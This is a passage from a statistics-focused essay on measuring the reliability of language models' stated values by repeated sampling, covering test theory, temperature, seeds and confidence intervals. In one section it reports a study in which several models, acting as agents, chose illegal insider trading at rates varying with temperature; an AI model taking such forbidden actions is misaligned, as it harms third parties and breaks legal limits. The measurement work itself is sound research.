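# Estimating the Reliability of Language Model Dispositions from Repeated Sampling

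## What is measured, and what reliability means for a single model

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement would give the same result if someone repeated it. Psychologists and examiners developed the idea for tests that people take. Researchers now give many of the same tests to large language models and report the scores as a model's values, preferences or personality traits. At each step in producing text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers on different occasions, so a statement about what a model values is always a summary of a particular batch of answers. Anyone who wants to rely on that summary has to find out how well it would hold for another batch, whether the researcher repeats the question, rewords it, asks it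 in a different conversation, or asks new questions.

Suppose a researcher asks a model, "Which matters more in a good society, freedom or equality? Answer with one word." The researcher asks 20 times, each time in a new conversation, and gets "freedom" 14 times and "equality" 6 times. From this, the researcher can estimate that the model answers "freedom" about 70% of the time when asked this question in these words with nothing before it, give or take about 20 percentage points. Readers usually want to conclude more, such as that the model ranks freedom above equality, that it leans further towards freedom than a rival model, or that it would side with freedom on questions about taxes and speech. All of those conclusions could be false even if the estimate is accurate. For example, the model may favour whichever word comes first, in which case it would have answered "equality" most of the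 time if the researcher had swapped the two words.

### The parts of a measurement

From here on, a *disposition* means a model's tendency to answer or act in a certain way, expressed as a distribution of responses under stated conditions. In the example, it is a pair of probabilities, roughly 0.7 and 0.3, for one model in one setup. A person who said "freedom" on 14 days out of 20 would seem undecided, and an interviewer might press for a final answer. A model, however, may have no final answer behind the split, and the researcher is trying to measure the split itself.

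An *item* is one question, dilemma or choice put to the model. A *draw* is one sampled answer to one item with every input held fixed. Papers often call a draw a seed or a run. The researcher above has one item and 20 draws.

*Temperature* is the setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities before the software samples an answer. The model gives each possible answer a raw score $z$, and the software makes the probability of that answer proportional to $e^{z/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. If "freedom" has a probability of 0.70 at temperature 1, it has 0.84 at temperature 0.5 and 0.60 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero the model answers "freedom" every time. So 20 out of 20 at temperature 0 need not reflect a stronger leaning than 14 out of 20 at temperature 1; the same raw scores can produce both. (The arithmetic is this simple only for one-word answers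 that the model gives straight away. If it writes out some reasoning first, temperature acts on every step of the reasoning and the effect on the answer is harder to predict.)

A *prompt variant* is a different wording or format of the instruction meant to ask the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives a usable rule for judging whether it does: variants must keep the task or scoring rubric, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring mode the same. Swapping the order of "freedom" and "equality" meets this rule. Asking which of the two most people prefer breaks it, because that is another question. Asking for a rating of each value from 1 to 5 also breaks it by changing the answer format, and is better treated as a different *instrument*, meaning a complete way of eliciting and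 scoring a disposition.

*Context* is whatever surrounds the item, including the system prompt (standing instructions that a company or developer places before the conversation), any persona the model has to play, the earlier conversation, the language, and the software the model is working in. An empty context also counts, though it is unusual for a model that most people use inside some product.

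These distinctions matter because the remedy for an unstable result depends on its cause. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* opens with a team that ranks ten models, reruns the evaluation the next day and finds that the top two have changed places. The cause could be a new prompt template, chance variation in sampling, or a different group of human judges. Adding more items would not reduce the variation caused by the judges. Setting the temperature to zero, a popular way of making results look stable, would not remove the effect of the template, because models answer differently under different formats even at that setting.

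### True score, error and the standard error

The oldest formal account of all this, classical test theory, rests on one equation:

$$X = T + E$$

$X$ is the score that the researcher observes, $T$ is the true score and $E$ is error. Neither $T$ nor $E$ can be observed, so the equation has no content until somebody defines them. As Robert Brennan explained in *Some Perspectives on Inconsistencies Among Measurement Models* (2004), $T$ is usually defined as the expected value of $X$ over replications of the measurement procedure, so the errors average to zero. A true score is therefore only a long-run average. For the freedom question, with "freedom" scored as 1 and "equality" as 0, it is the share of "freedom" answers the researcher would get from endless draws in the same setup. This definition leaves open whether that share corresponds to anything one would call a value.

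For people, those endless replications can only be imagined. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Functional Thought Experiments*, retell the story that test theorists have used to get round this problem. An interviewer asks a Mr. Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, brainwashes him, and repeats the process many times. His true score is the proportion of favourable answers. Without the brainwashing, his answers would not be independent of one another, because people remember what they said, get tired and become familiar with the test.

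A language model comes close to being a real Mr. Brown, because a new conversation retains nothing from the previous one, provided that the software carries no memory across conversations and the company does not quietly update the model in between. A researcher can therefore carry out the long run of repetitions that is only hypothetical in human testing, for as long as the budget lasts. But draws are by far the easiest part of a study to repeat, and a researcher with ten thousand of them can forget that they are all responses to one wording of one question.

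With true scores in hand, reliability has a simple definition. It is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_T}{\sigma^2_T + \sigma^2_E}$$

The standard error of measurement is the typical size of the error in one score. It equals $S\sqrt{1-r}$, where $S$ is the standard deviation of the observed scores and $r$ is the reliability. If a set of models takes a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.75, the standard error is 0.4, and a gap of 0.3 between two models is very weak evidence of a real difference. The standard error is in the units of the scale, while reliability is a ratio between 0 and 1, and this difference matters when there is only one model.

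Both statistics depend on what counts as a replication. Brennan points out that a reliability coefficient has as many values as there are definitions of a replication. He also warns that researchers often intend a condition to vary across replications but have only one instance of it in their data. The coefficient will then probably be too high and the error too small. The freedom question has this problem if the researcher means the result to cover other wordings but has tried only one.

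Reliability is also distinct from validity, which is whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. The standard example, also used in the Stanford chapter, is a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are reliable but wrong. Language models provide more extreme examples. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models, and five of them returned the same number for every item, including items that describe opposite traits. Their answers were perfectly consistent, but their scores carry no information about personality. They show an extreme form of response bias, a tendency to favour one end of a scale, one label or one position whatever the item is about.

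Less extreme models can also give steady scores that do not reflect their behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found correlations of at least .965 between runs of its questionnaire, but the models' descriptions of themselves did not match their behaviour. It rightly concludes only that the scales are reliable measures of how each model describes itself. Evidence of validity has to come from outside the questionnaire. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), for example, compared test scores for sexism, racism and morality with what models did in realistic tasks.

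Textbooks often add that reliability is necessary for validity. In the Stanford chapter's strong version of this claim, a procedure that gives a different result every time cannot be measuring anything about the model. This needs some care for dispositions, because single answers to the freedom question often differ, yet the proportion of "freedom" will be very close from one batch of 500 draws to the next. Variation between draws is noise if we want one answer, but it is part of the finding if we want the distribution, and then the only error comes from estimating that distribution with a limited number of draws.

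### Generalizability theory

Classical test theory combines all sources of measurement error in a single term. In 1957 the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues began writing a handbook of measurement. They planned to spend the first few weeks on reliability, which they thought was already well understood, but they never moved on to the rest of the handbook. The papers they tried to summarize were convincing but contradicted one another. In the book published in 1972, Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam replaced the single error term with several, using the analysis of variance that the statistician R. A. Fisher had introduced in the 1920s. They called the result generalizability theory.

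Each of its terms corresponds to a decision that anyone studying a language model has to make anyway. The *object of measurement* is the thing whose differences the study is designed to detect, which in education is usually a student. A *facet* is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the item, the prompt variant, the context or the draw. The *universe* is the set of all conditions to which the result is meant to generalize. The *universe score*, which replaces the true score, is the average score over all of those conditions.

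The theory leaves the choice of universe to the investigator. Brennan's teaching module *Generalizability Theory* (1992) illustrates this with an invented investigator, Mary Smith, who wants to assess writing and decides which essay topics and raters she would accept. A colleague with other raters in mind may find her results of little use, but that does not make them wrong. Similarly, one researcher may care about how a model answers survey questions in formal English, and another about how it answers teenagers late at night. These are different universes, and the same model can have a different universe score in each.

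Take a study in which several models ($m$) answer several items ($i$) in several prompt variants ($v$), with a number of draws ($d$) for every combination. One score then breaks up as follows, where $\mu$ is the overall average and each $\nu$ is a departure from it:

$$X_{mivd} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_i + \nu_v + \nu_{mi} + \nu_{mv} + \nu_{iv} + \nu_{miv} + \nu_{d:miv}$$

The term $\nu_v$ is the effect of a wording that all models share. The interaction $\nu_{mv}$ is the additional effect of that wording that varies by model. The last term is the effect of the individual draw. Each term's variance is called a *variance component*, and the total variance is the sum of these components. A G-study estimates the components, and a D-study uses them to calculate how reliable a planned design would be.

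The interactions tend to cause the most trouble. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) applied the theory to a statistic that compares a model's internal activity on prompts that announce a test with its activity on prompts that look like ordinary use. Differences between models accounted for a small share of the variance. Most of the rest came from the interaction between model and prompt, which means that the models' ranking changed with the prompt. Researchers can fix such a comparison by averaging over more prompts, but not by adding evaluation items. An analysis with a single error term would not have shown which of these would help.

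*Crossed and nested facets.* Two facets are crossed when every condition of one appears with every condition of the other. If a researcher writes five instruction templates and puts all 30 items into each, items and templates are crossed. If the researcher writes five paraphrases of each item separately, the paraphrases are nested within items, because the third paraphrase of the freedom question is unrelated to the third paraphrase of a question about loyalty. Draws are nested for the same reason, and the colon in the last term of the equation marks this. In a nested design, the researcher cannot separate the general effect of a wording from its effect on a particular item.

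The worst case is a facet with only one condition. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of training slides from NCME (the National Council on Measurement in Education in the United States), uses Brennan's name for this, "the problem of one". The facet's effect is then mixed with some other effect and cannot be estimated from the data, and the resulting statistics are biased. The 20 answers about freedom have this problem for three facets, since they use only one item, one wording and one context.

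*Relative and absolute error.* Imagine that placing "freedom" first in the question adds ten percentage points to every model's rate of answering "freedom". A ranking of the models would be unharmed, but the statement "this model picks freedom 70% of the time" would be off by ten points. Relative error contains only what disturbs the rank order, and that means the interactions with the object of measurement, plus the draws. Absolute error also contains whatever shifts all the scores together. There is a coefficient for each. The *generalizability coefficient* is the universe-score variance divided by itself plus relative error variance. The *dependability coefficient* has absolute error variance in the same place, so it can never be higher. (For a plain table of objects by items, the generalizability coefficient is the same number as Cronbach's alpha.)

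In the example that Brennan works through, the variance between students' universe scores is 0.25. Each student writes on three essay topics and two raters mark every essay. Relative error variance comes to 0.09 and absolute error variance to 0.12, so the two coefficients are

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.09} = 0.74 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.12} = 0.68$$

*Random and fixed facets.* A facet is random if the conditions in the study stand in for a larger set that the researcher also wants to cover. It is fixed if the researcher would use the same conditions every time and claims nothing about others. Suppose a second investigator takes over Brennan's data and cares only about those three essay topics. Some students do better on one topic than on another. This variation counted as error when topic was a random facet, but now it counts as a real difference between students, so the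 generalizability coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.88. The essays and marks are the same, but the investigator can no longer claim anything about a fourth topic. Nor can the investigator fix every facet, because all error variances would then be zero by definition, and as Brennan remarks, no measurement is that precise.

For language models, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* sensibly treats items, prompt variants and draws as random, and temperature, the model and the scoring method as fixed. A researcher can reduce the random factors' contribution to measurement error by averaging over more items, variants and draws. More draws at temperature 1 don't show what happens at temperature 0.2, so a researcher interested in both settings has to run both and report the results side by side. Context can be treated as fixed or random. A company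 that will deploy a model under one system prompt can reasonably fix it. Someone who writes without qualification that "the model values freedom" has implicitly treated context as random and should have sampled several contexts.

### The difficulty with one model

Reliability coefficients were designed to show how well a measurement tells objects apart. Their numerator is the universe-score variance, which is the spread among those objects. If a study has only one model and treats it as the object, this variance is zero. The coefficient is then zero if there is any error, however small, and undefined (zero divided by zero) if there is none. A model that answers "freedom" 20 times out of 20 therefore has an undefined reliability coefficient on that item, rather than a coefficient of 1.

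This matters because many questions about language models concern a single model. For example, a company may want to know how its new system will behave, or an auditor may have only one system to assess. They have three options.

Researchers can calculate a reliability coefficient by comparing the model with others, but its value depends on which models they include. Suppose each model answers the freedom question 20 times, and assume that the error variance of every model's proportion is 0.0105, which is what 20 draws give at a probability of 0.7. If the models' long-run proportions have a standard deviation of 0.20, the reliability is $0.04/(0.04+0.0105)$, or 0.79. In a group of closely related models with a standard deviation of 0.05, it is 0.19. The original model's 20 answers are the same in both cases. The low coefficient in the second group shows that the study cannot reliably tell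 those models apart, not that any one of them is erratic.

Some researchers create varied respondents from a single model. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) did this by sampling many prompts and personas, which produced enough variation to calculate the usual reliability coefficients. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) calls this the "LLM as a population" perspective and contrasts it with work that treats the model as a single individual and checks whether its answers stay stable when the items or their presentation change slightly. Both approaches are legitimate, but they answer different questions. Sampling personas measures the personas, so a high coefficient means that the questionnaire can distinguish a model playing a shy librarian from the same model playing a loud salesman. It doesn't show how the model answers when it isn't assigned a persona.

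The second way is to treat the items as the objects of measurement and study one model's profile across them. Brennan's module allows this, since the objects are usually persons but can be school classes or anything else. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) even treats the language models as a facet, alongside the prompts, with item-observation pairs as the objects. For one model with 30 value questions, the numerator becomes the variance among the 30 universe scores, and the coefficient measures how well the study can distinguish items on which the model leans strongly from items on which it leans weakly or the other way. This gives a proper coefficient for a single model, and it suits claims such as "this model puts honesty above loyalty and loyalty above obedience".

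The coefficient for a single model's profile depends on the choice of items, much as the earlier coefficient depended on the choice of models. Adding one question that nearly everyone would answer "yes" and one that nearly everyone would answer "no" raises the coefficient without measuring the contested questions any more precisely. A steady profile also may not be specific to the model. All models might put honesty above obedience, and data from one model cannot show whether they do. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) addresses this by measuring several models across the same outcomes and treating the model-by-outcome component, the part of a profile that differs from model to model, as its signal. It reports no coefficient for the model facet on its own. Finally, a profile whose answers never change between draws automatically gets a perfect coefficient. In a pilot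 described in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a model graded 20 responses and gave the same scores on both occasions, so the coefficient was 1.000, as it would have been for a bad judge that repeated its scores.

The third way is to report one probability or mean with its standard error instead of a reliability coefficient. This is often the best option for a single model, and I suspect it is underused mainly because a standard error looks less impressive than a reliability of 0.95.

 

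A standard error can be calculated without other models or any spread among items, and it is in the units that readers care about. It should be reported with a statement of which facets it covers. The standard error of about 0.10 around the 70% for "freedom", for example, covers only variation between draws. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, calculates its 95% intervals by resampling its 225 vignettes 2,000 times. It states that the intervals reflect the sampling of items, assuming the vignettes represent a broader domain, and that they do not cover variation between prompts.

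The table sorts four common claims by what each requires. "Must vary" means that the study has to include at least two conditions of the facet, and preferably many more. All other facets stay fixed, and the claim applies only to the conditions at which they were fixed. If several items represent each value in the second claim, items have to vary within values as well. If the third claim involves only two models, a coefficient would be based on the spread between two points, so it is better to report the difference with its standard error.

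| Claim | Object of measurement | Facets that must vary | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| This answer recurs | One model's answer to one item in one setup | Draw | A probability with its standard error |
| This ordering of values survives rewording | The items or values in one model's profile | Prompt variant, draw | A generalizability coefficient for the profile |
| This model differs from that one | Models | Item, prompt variant, draw; context too, if the claim reaches beyond one | A generalizability coefficient for models, or a difference with its standard error |
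| This average holds for new items | One model's average score | Item, draw | A mean with a standard error that includes the sampling of items |

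## Asking one item many times

The smallest possible study of a disposition has one item, one wording and a number of draws, like the 20 answers about freedom and equality. If every conversation starts afresh, the draws are independent and each has the same probability $p$ of being "freedom". Score "freedom" as 1 and "equality" as 0. A single draw then has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is largest (0.25) when the model is evenly split and zero when it always gives the same answer. The share of "freedom" among $K$ draws, written $\hat p$, is an estimate of $p$ with a standard error of

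$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

The true $p$ is unknown, so researchers use the observed share instead. For 14 out of 20, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/20}$, or about 0.10, and an interval of plus or minus two standard errors runs from 0.50 to 0.90. A result of 14 out of 20 is weak evidence of any leaning, since an evenly split model would answer "freedom" 14 or more times in about 6% of such batches. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws. With an observed share of 0.7, a standard error of 0.05 takes about 80 draws, and one of 0.01 takes about 2,000.

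If the software provides the model's probabilities, a researcher can read $p$ for a one-word answer directly instead of sampling. Many companies don't provide them, and an answer that follows a long piece of reasoning has no single probability to read.

### Intervals near 0 and 1

The Wald interval, which extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, fails when nearly all the answers agree. When all 20 of 20 answers agree, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. Suppose the model answers "equality" 5% of the time. Then 36% of batches of 20 draws ($0.95^{20}$) will contain no "equality", and the interval will miss the true rate in all of them, though it is supposed to miss only 5% of the time.

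A better approach is to ask how common the other answer could be without making the observed result too surprising. If its probability is $q$, the chance of 20 draws without it is $(1-q)^{20}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $q = 1 - 0.05^{1/20}$, or about 0.14. So after 20 identical answers, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the other answer is about 14%. A handy approximation is $3/K$. It takes about 300 identical draws to bring the limit down to 1%. (Identical answers raise further questions about the item and the scale, which come up later under pinned answers.)

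Applying the same reasoning at both ends gives the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval. It covers the truth at least 95% of the time, whatever $p$ is, but is usually wider than it needs to be. The Wilson interval is a good default:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2K} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{K} + \dfrac{z^2}{4K^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{K}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The Wilson interval's coverage is close to 95% on average, even with few draws, though it dips below that for some values of $p$. For 14 successes in 20 draws, the Wilson interval runs from 0.48 to 0.85 and the exact interval from 0.46 to 0.88.

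Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, used a Wilson bound to limit how often two judge models would record opposite sides for the same free-text decision about a moral dilemma. They never did so in the 22,471 cases where both recorded a side, which puts the upper limit at 0.02%. Huang notes that the bound is unclustered, so it treats the cases as independent even though they all come from a small set of dilemmas. All the intervals in this section make the same assumption.

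### Rating scales

If the answers are ratings, the standard error of the mean is $s/\sqrt{K}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $K$ ratings. Suppose we ask a model 20 times to rate the importance of freedom from 1 to 5, and it gives three 3s, twelve 4s and five 5s. The mean is 4.1, the standard deviation is 0.64 and the standard error is 0.14.

Models with different dispositions can have the same mean rating. For example, one model might always answer 3, while another answers 1 half the time and 5 the other half. It is therefore safer to report the share of each rating along with the mean, with a Wilson interval for any share that matters.

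Identical ratings cause the same problem as identical choices. After 20 ratings of 5, the standard deviation is zero, but other ratings could still make up as much as 14% of answers. If all of these other ratings were 1s, the long-run mean would be about 4.4.

### Temperature changes what the draws estimate

For two one-word answers, the rule that turns raw scores into probabilities reduces to

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/\tau}}$$

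Here $d$ is the raw score of "freedom" minus the raw score of "equality", and $\tau$ is the temperature. With $d = 1$, $p$ is 0.73 at temperature 1 and 0.88 at temperature 0.5, and it approaches 1 as the temperature approaches 0. A researcher who samples at temperature 0.5 is therefore estimating 0.88, and will not get closer to 0.73 by collecting more draws.

At temperature 0 only the sign of $d$ matters, so a model that barely leaned towards freedom on each of 30 items would seem unanimous. This affects published work on values. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a benchmark of 15,000 questions about everyday dilemmas, each with four actions that stood for different values. They set the temperature to 0, or to 0.01 where the service did not allow 0, and found almost identical value profiles, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between models. At that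 setting an answer shows which action the model favoured most, but not by how much, so the models could still differ considerably in how strongly they favour it.

A sensible temperature is the one at which people will use the model, though no temperature is correct in general. Researchers should also report any other sampling settings. Top-p, a common one, removes the least likely continuations before sampling and can eliminate an answer that would otherwise appear 5% of the time. Models sampled at the same temperature can still differ in how decisive they are. Huang sampled every model at temperature 1 and fitted how sharply each model's yes-or-no verdicts switched as its separately measured view of a dilemma moved from one side to the other. The width of that transition ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 across models, on a scale where views run from −1 to 1.

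The formula does not cover answers that follow long reasoning, because their probability is an average over all the lines of reasoning the model might write.

An experiment reported by Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, shows how irregular the results can be. They gave seven models a published scenario in which an AI agent has the opportunity to engage in illegal insider trading. Each model went through it 300 times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, with top-p switched off. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused throughout. The other four did not behave alike:

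| Model | How often it broke the law |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% at temperature 0, rising to 53.3% at 0.6, then falling |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% at temperature 0, about 30% from 0.7 upwards |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 59% to 76% at all temperatures, drifting down as temperature rose |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No rates by temperature given |

Under the two-option formula, a rate below 50% can only rise towards 50% as the temperature rises, so DeepSeek's later fall does not fit. Mistral's rates don't fit at the bottom of the temperature range, where the formula allows only 0% or 100%. Changing the temperature moved DeepSeek's rate by 48 percentage points, while the sampling error of 300 draws is at most 2.9 points.

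### Seeds, and why temperature 0 can still vary

A seed is the number that starts the software's random number generator. With the same seed, prompt, model and software, the generator produces the same random numbers and the model should give the same answer. Fixing the seed makes a result easier to reproduce but does not reduce the uncertainty about $p$, because 20 calls with one seed are a single draw copied 20 times. Getting 20 separate draws requires a different seed for each call.

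Draws are nested within an item and a prompt, so a researcher could shuffle them within each item without losing information. This affects how best to estimate how much a model's average score varies from run to run. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared two methods that estimate this same quantity. The first is to run the whole questionnaire five times and take the variance of the five averages. The second is to calculate the variance among the five answers to each item, average these variances over items, and divide by the number of items. In a simulation with 100 items, the first method's estimates had about 500 times the variance of the second's, because five averages are very little data.

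The second method assumes that the draws for different items are independent, but reusing a seed can break this assumption. If a researcher sets the same seed before each of 30 one-word questions, the same random number may determine all 30 answers. An unusual number would then lead to less likely answers on many questions at once. Using a different seed for every call avoids the problem.

Models that run on a company's servers often give varying answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the software chooses nothing at random. Computers round off after each addition, so the sum of a long list of numbers can depend slightly on the order of addition. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes this explanation to researchers at Thinking Machines Lab. The calculation may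 be repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their request joins.

The differences are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two options with nearly equal scores, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. If this happens early in a long piece of reasoning, everything after it may change too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on probabilities across several chip types and batch sizes. The effect was negligible near 0 and 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where the probabilities for contested value questions tend to fall. Fixing the seed does not help, because the variation does not come from the random number generator. Some software gives the same result whatever the batch, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that the systems companies use to run models have begun to adopt it.

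Variation at temperature 0 is no substitute for sampling. If 3 out of 20 answers differ at temperature 0, the model does not necessarily give the other answer with a probability of 15% at temperature 1, because the split at temperature 0 depends on how close the options are to a tie and on how busy the server was.

### Variation between draws and variation between items

With several items, the scores vary for two reasons. The model may answer the same item differently on different draws, and it may lean differently on different items. Wang separates the two with the law of total variance. Writing $A(x,\epsilon)$ for the score on item $x$ with random draw $\epsilon$,

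$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

The first term on the right is the variance of the items' long-run averages, which Wang calls data noise. The second is the average variance between draws of the same item, which Wang calls prediction noise. If a model answers "freedom" 90% of the time on one item and 50% of the time on another, the long-run averages have a variance of 0.04. The draw variances are 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. The total is 0.21, which equals $0.7 \times 0.3$, as it must for any set of two-option items with an overall average of 0.7.

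More draws reduce only the second term. To reduce the error from the choice of items, a researcher needs more items.

Wang's main finding is that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise when two models are compared on the same questions. A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels much of the variation between questions, but it does not cancel the noise from the draws, which are independent. Averaging several draws per question can therefore greatly improve the chance of detecting a real difference.

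Wang uses the example of models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. With one draw per problem, two models' overall scores must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many draws per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

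All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, and Wang leaves open whether the pattern holds elsewhere. It should hold for value questions if the models being compared tend to favor the same answers on the same items, but data noise would be much higher for two models with opposite values. Averaging also makes very small differences statistically significant. Wang imagines two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, one with a 60% chance of getting each question right and the other with a 61% chance. Enough draws will show that the models differ, but someone still has to decide whether one percentage point matters.

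### The repeatability of a profile

The same two variances show how well a single model's profile of items would hold up under new draws. Let $s^2_{\text{item}}$ be the variance of the items' long-run averages and $s^2_{\text{draw}}$ the average variance between draws. With $K$ draws per item, the repeatability of the profile is

$$\frac{s^2_{\text{item}}}{s^2_{\text{item}} + s^2_{\text{draw}}/K}$$

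This is a generalizability coefficient with items as the objects of measurement and draws as the only facet. If the variance between items is 0.09 and the variance between draws of the same item is 0.12, the coefficient is 0.43 for one draw per item, 0.79 for five and 0.88 for ten. A single pass through the questionnaire would therefore rank this model's values poorly, and ten passes would rank them fairly well, as long as the wording and context stay the same.

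The observed shares vary more than the long-run shares because each contains some sampling error, so their variance is $s^2_{\text{item}} + s^2_{\text{draw}}/K$. With five draws in this example, it would be 0.114 instead of 0.09. Subtracting the estimated draw variance divided by $K$ from their variance corrects the estimate of $s^2_{\text{item}}$. The error can be much worse in comparisons of two similar models, where little item variance is left. In a test with five draws per question on a mathematics benchmark, Wang found a typical error of about 70% without the correction, and adding questions did not remove it.

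Lowering the temperature raises the repeatability coefficient without improving the measurement. In the example, the two variances add up to 0.21, the total for an average of 0.7. If the answers stopped varying at temperature 0 and the average stayed at 0.7, the whole 0.21 would become item variance and the repeatability would be 1. Wang observed a milder version of this effect on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise dominated at temperature 0.2, but their total was about the same.

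### Repeating the same prompts

Studies often report repeatability as the percentage of prompts that get the same answer twice. For a two-option item, two independent draws disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the draw variance. If a model answers "freedom" 70% of the time, two of its answers will match only 58% of the time, even if nothing about the model has changed.

This helps in reading Huang's results. At temperature 1, Huang sent three models exactly the same prompts about moral dilemmas on two occasions and compared the answers wherever both were usable:

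| Model | Time between occasions | Pairs of answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | Four weeks | 2,981 | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | Two weeks | 5,440 | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | 3 to 14 days | 5,251 | 85.6% |

An average draw variance of 0.07 could produce Luna's lower figure even if the model had not changed. When Huang averaged the answers into a position on each dilemma, on a scale from −1 to 1, Luna's average shift between occasions was 0.001 (95% interval −0.024 to 0.026). Its average position was therefore steady, although its individual answers were less repeatable than those of the Claude models. High agreement can also come from bias, because if a model keeps answering "no", its answers will match very often. Sonnet 4.5 had the largest yes-no bias in the study, with a strong pull towards "no".

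In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, Lee (2026) had eight models choose between competing values, kinds of evidence and sources at temperature 0. Each model's choices agreed between repeated runs 91.7% to 98.6% of the time. Lee says the runs were three to four weeks apart, but this is hard to reconcile with the paper's April date, because two of the models were first accessed on 9 and 10 April. Sampling cannot explain the disagreements at temperature 0, so they must come from numerical differences or changes to the service. Each model also had to make up a dilemma before choosing, so a small early difference in its text could lead to a different choice.

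People are not perfectly consistent either. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang and colleagues showed 47 people five of their scenarios a second time in the same session, and the participants chose the same action 69.4% of the time. The options were in a new order the second time, so this is a harder test than repeating an identical prompt.

*Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) reports a much higher figure, an intraclass correlation of 0.997, for JEV, a model that returns a probability for each answer option instead of text. The study combined 24 survey questions, two languages and 25 persona conditions into 1,200 prompts, and ran each prompt 30 times. It used the probabilities from each run to calculate an average answer on a five-point scale. The intraclass correlation here is the share of variance in those averages that is due to differences between prompts.

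The 0.997 reflects only small fluctuations in the probabilities, because JEV has no temperature or seed and each call returns the whole distribution instead of one draw from it. Single answers sampled from those probabilities would vary far more. Despite the small fluctuations, the most probable option was the same in all 30 calls for only 83% to 89% of prompts across eight ways of formulating the request. Keeping only the top option makes near-ties unstable, just as temperature 0 does.

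Binomial error can be used to check whether repeated runs vary more than they should. Libert and colleagues repeated their insider-trading test in six runs of 300 draws. The rates varied by 3 to 10 percentage points from run to run, and lowering the temperature did not reduce the variation. They do not state whether these figures are standard deviations or gaps between the highest and lowest runs. Sampling alone gives a 300-draw rate a standard deviation of 2.9 points if the true rate is 50% and 1.3 points if it is 5%, so the gap between the highest and lowest of six runs would be about 7 points or 3 points, respectively. If the reported figures are gaps, sampling accounts for most of them. If they are standard deviations, 10 points is more than three times what sampling can produce, and something else must have changed between runs.

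The service behind a model's name can change. Huang compared answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August, using the same model identifier and software to send the prompts. One measure of the model's sensitivity to the order of the options roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while a measure of its response to reversed questions stayed at −0.273. The model also began refusing two dilemmas it had previously answered. An average over both kinds of bias could easily have hidden the change. Huang recommends that researchers who collect data at different times repeat some of the earlier prompts and check the differences before combining the results.

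## Changing the wording and the context

Suppose the researcher with the freedom question collects 10,000 draws instead of 20 and still gets "freedom" 70% of the time. The standard error falls to about half a percentage point. The researcher then puts "equality" first in the question, and the share of "freedom" drops to 40%. The first 10,000 answers could not have revealed this effect, because the original word order influenced every draw in the same way and averaging only reduces variation between draws.

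Spreading the same number of draws over several prompts is therefore usually better than repeating one prompt. *GYROval* reviews an earlier experiment that compared the two approaches at equal cost. Splitting the samples between different orders of the options, instead of repeating one order, raised agreement from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT. These gains are small, but they add no cost.

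### Building the prompt facet

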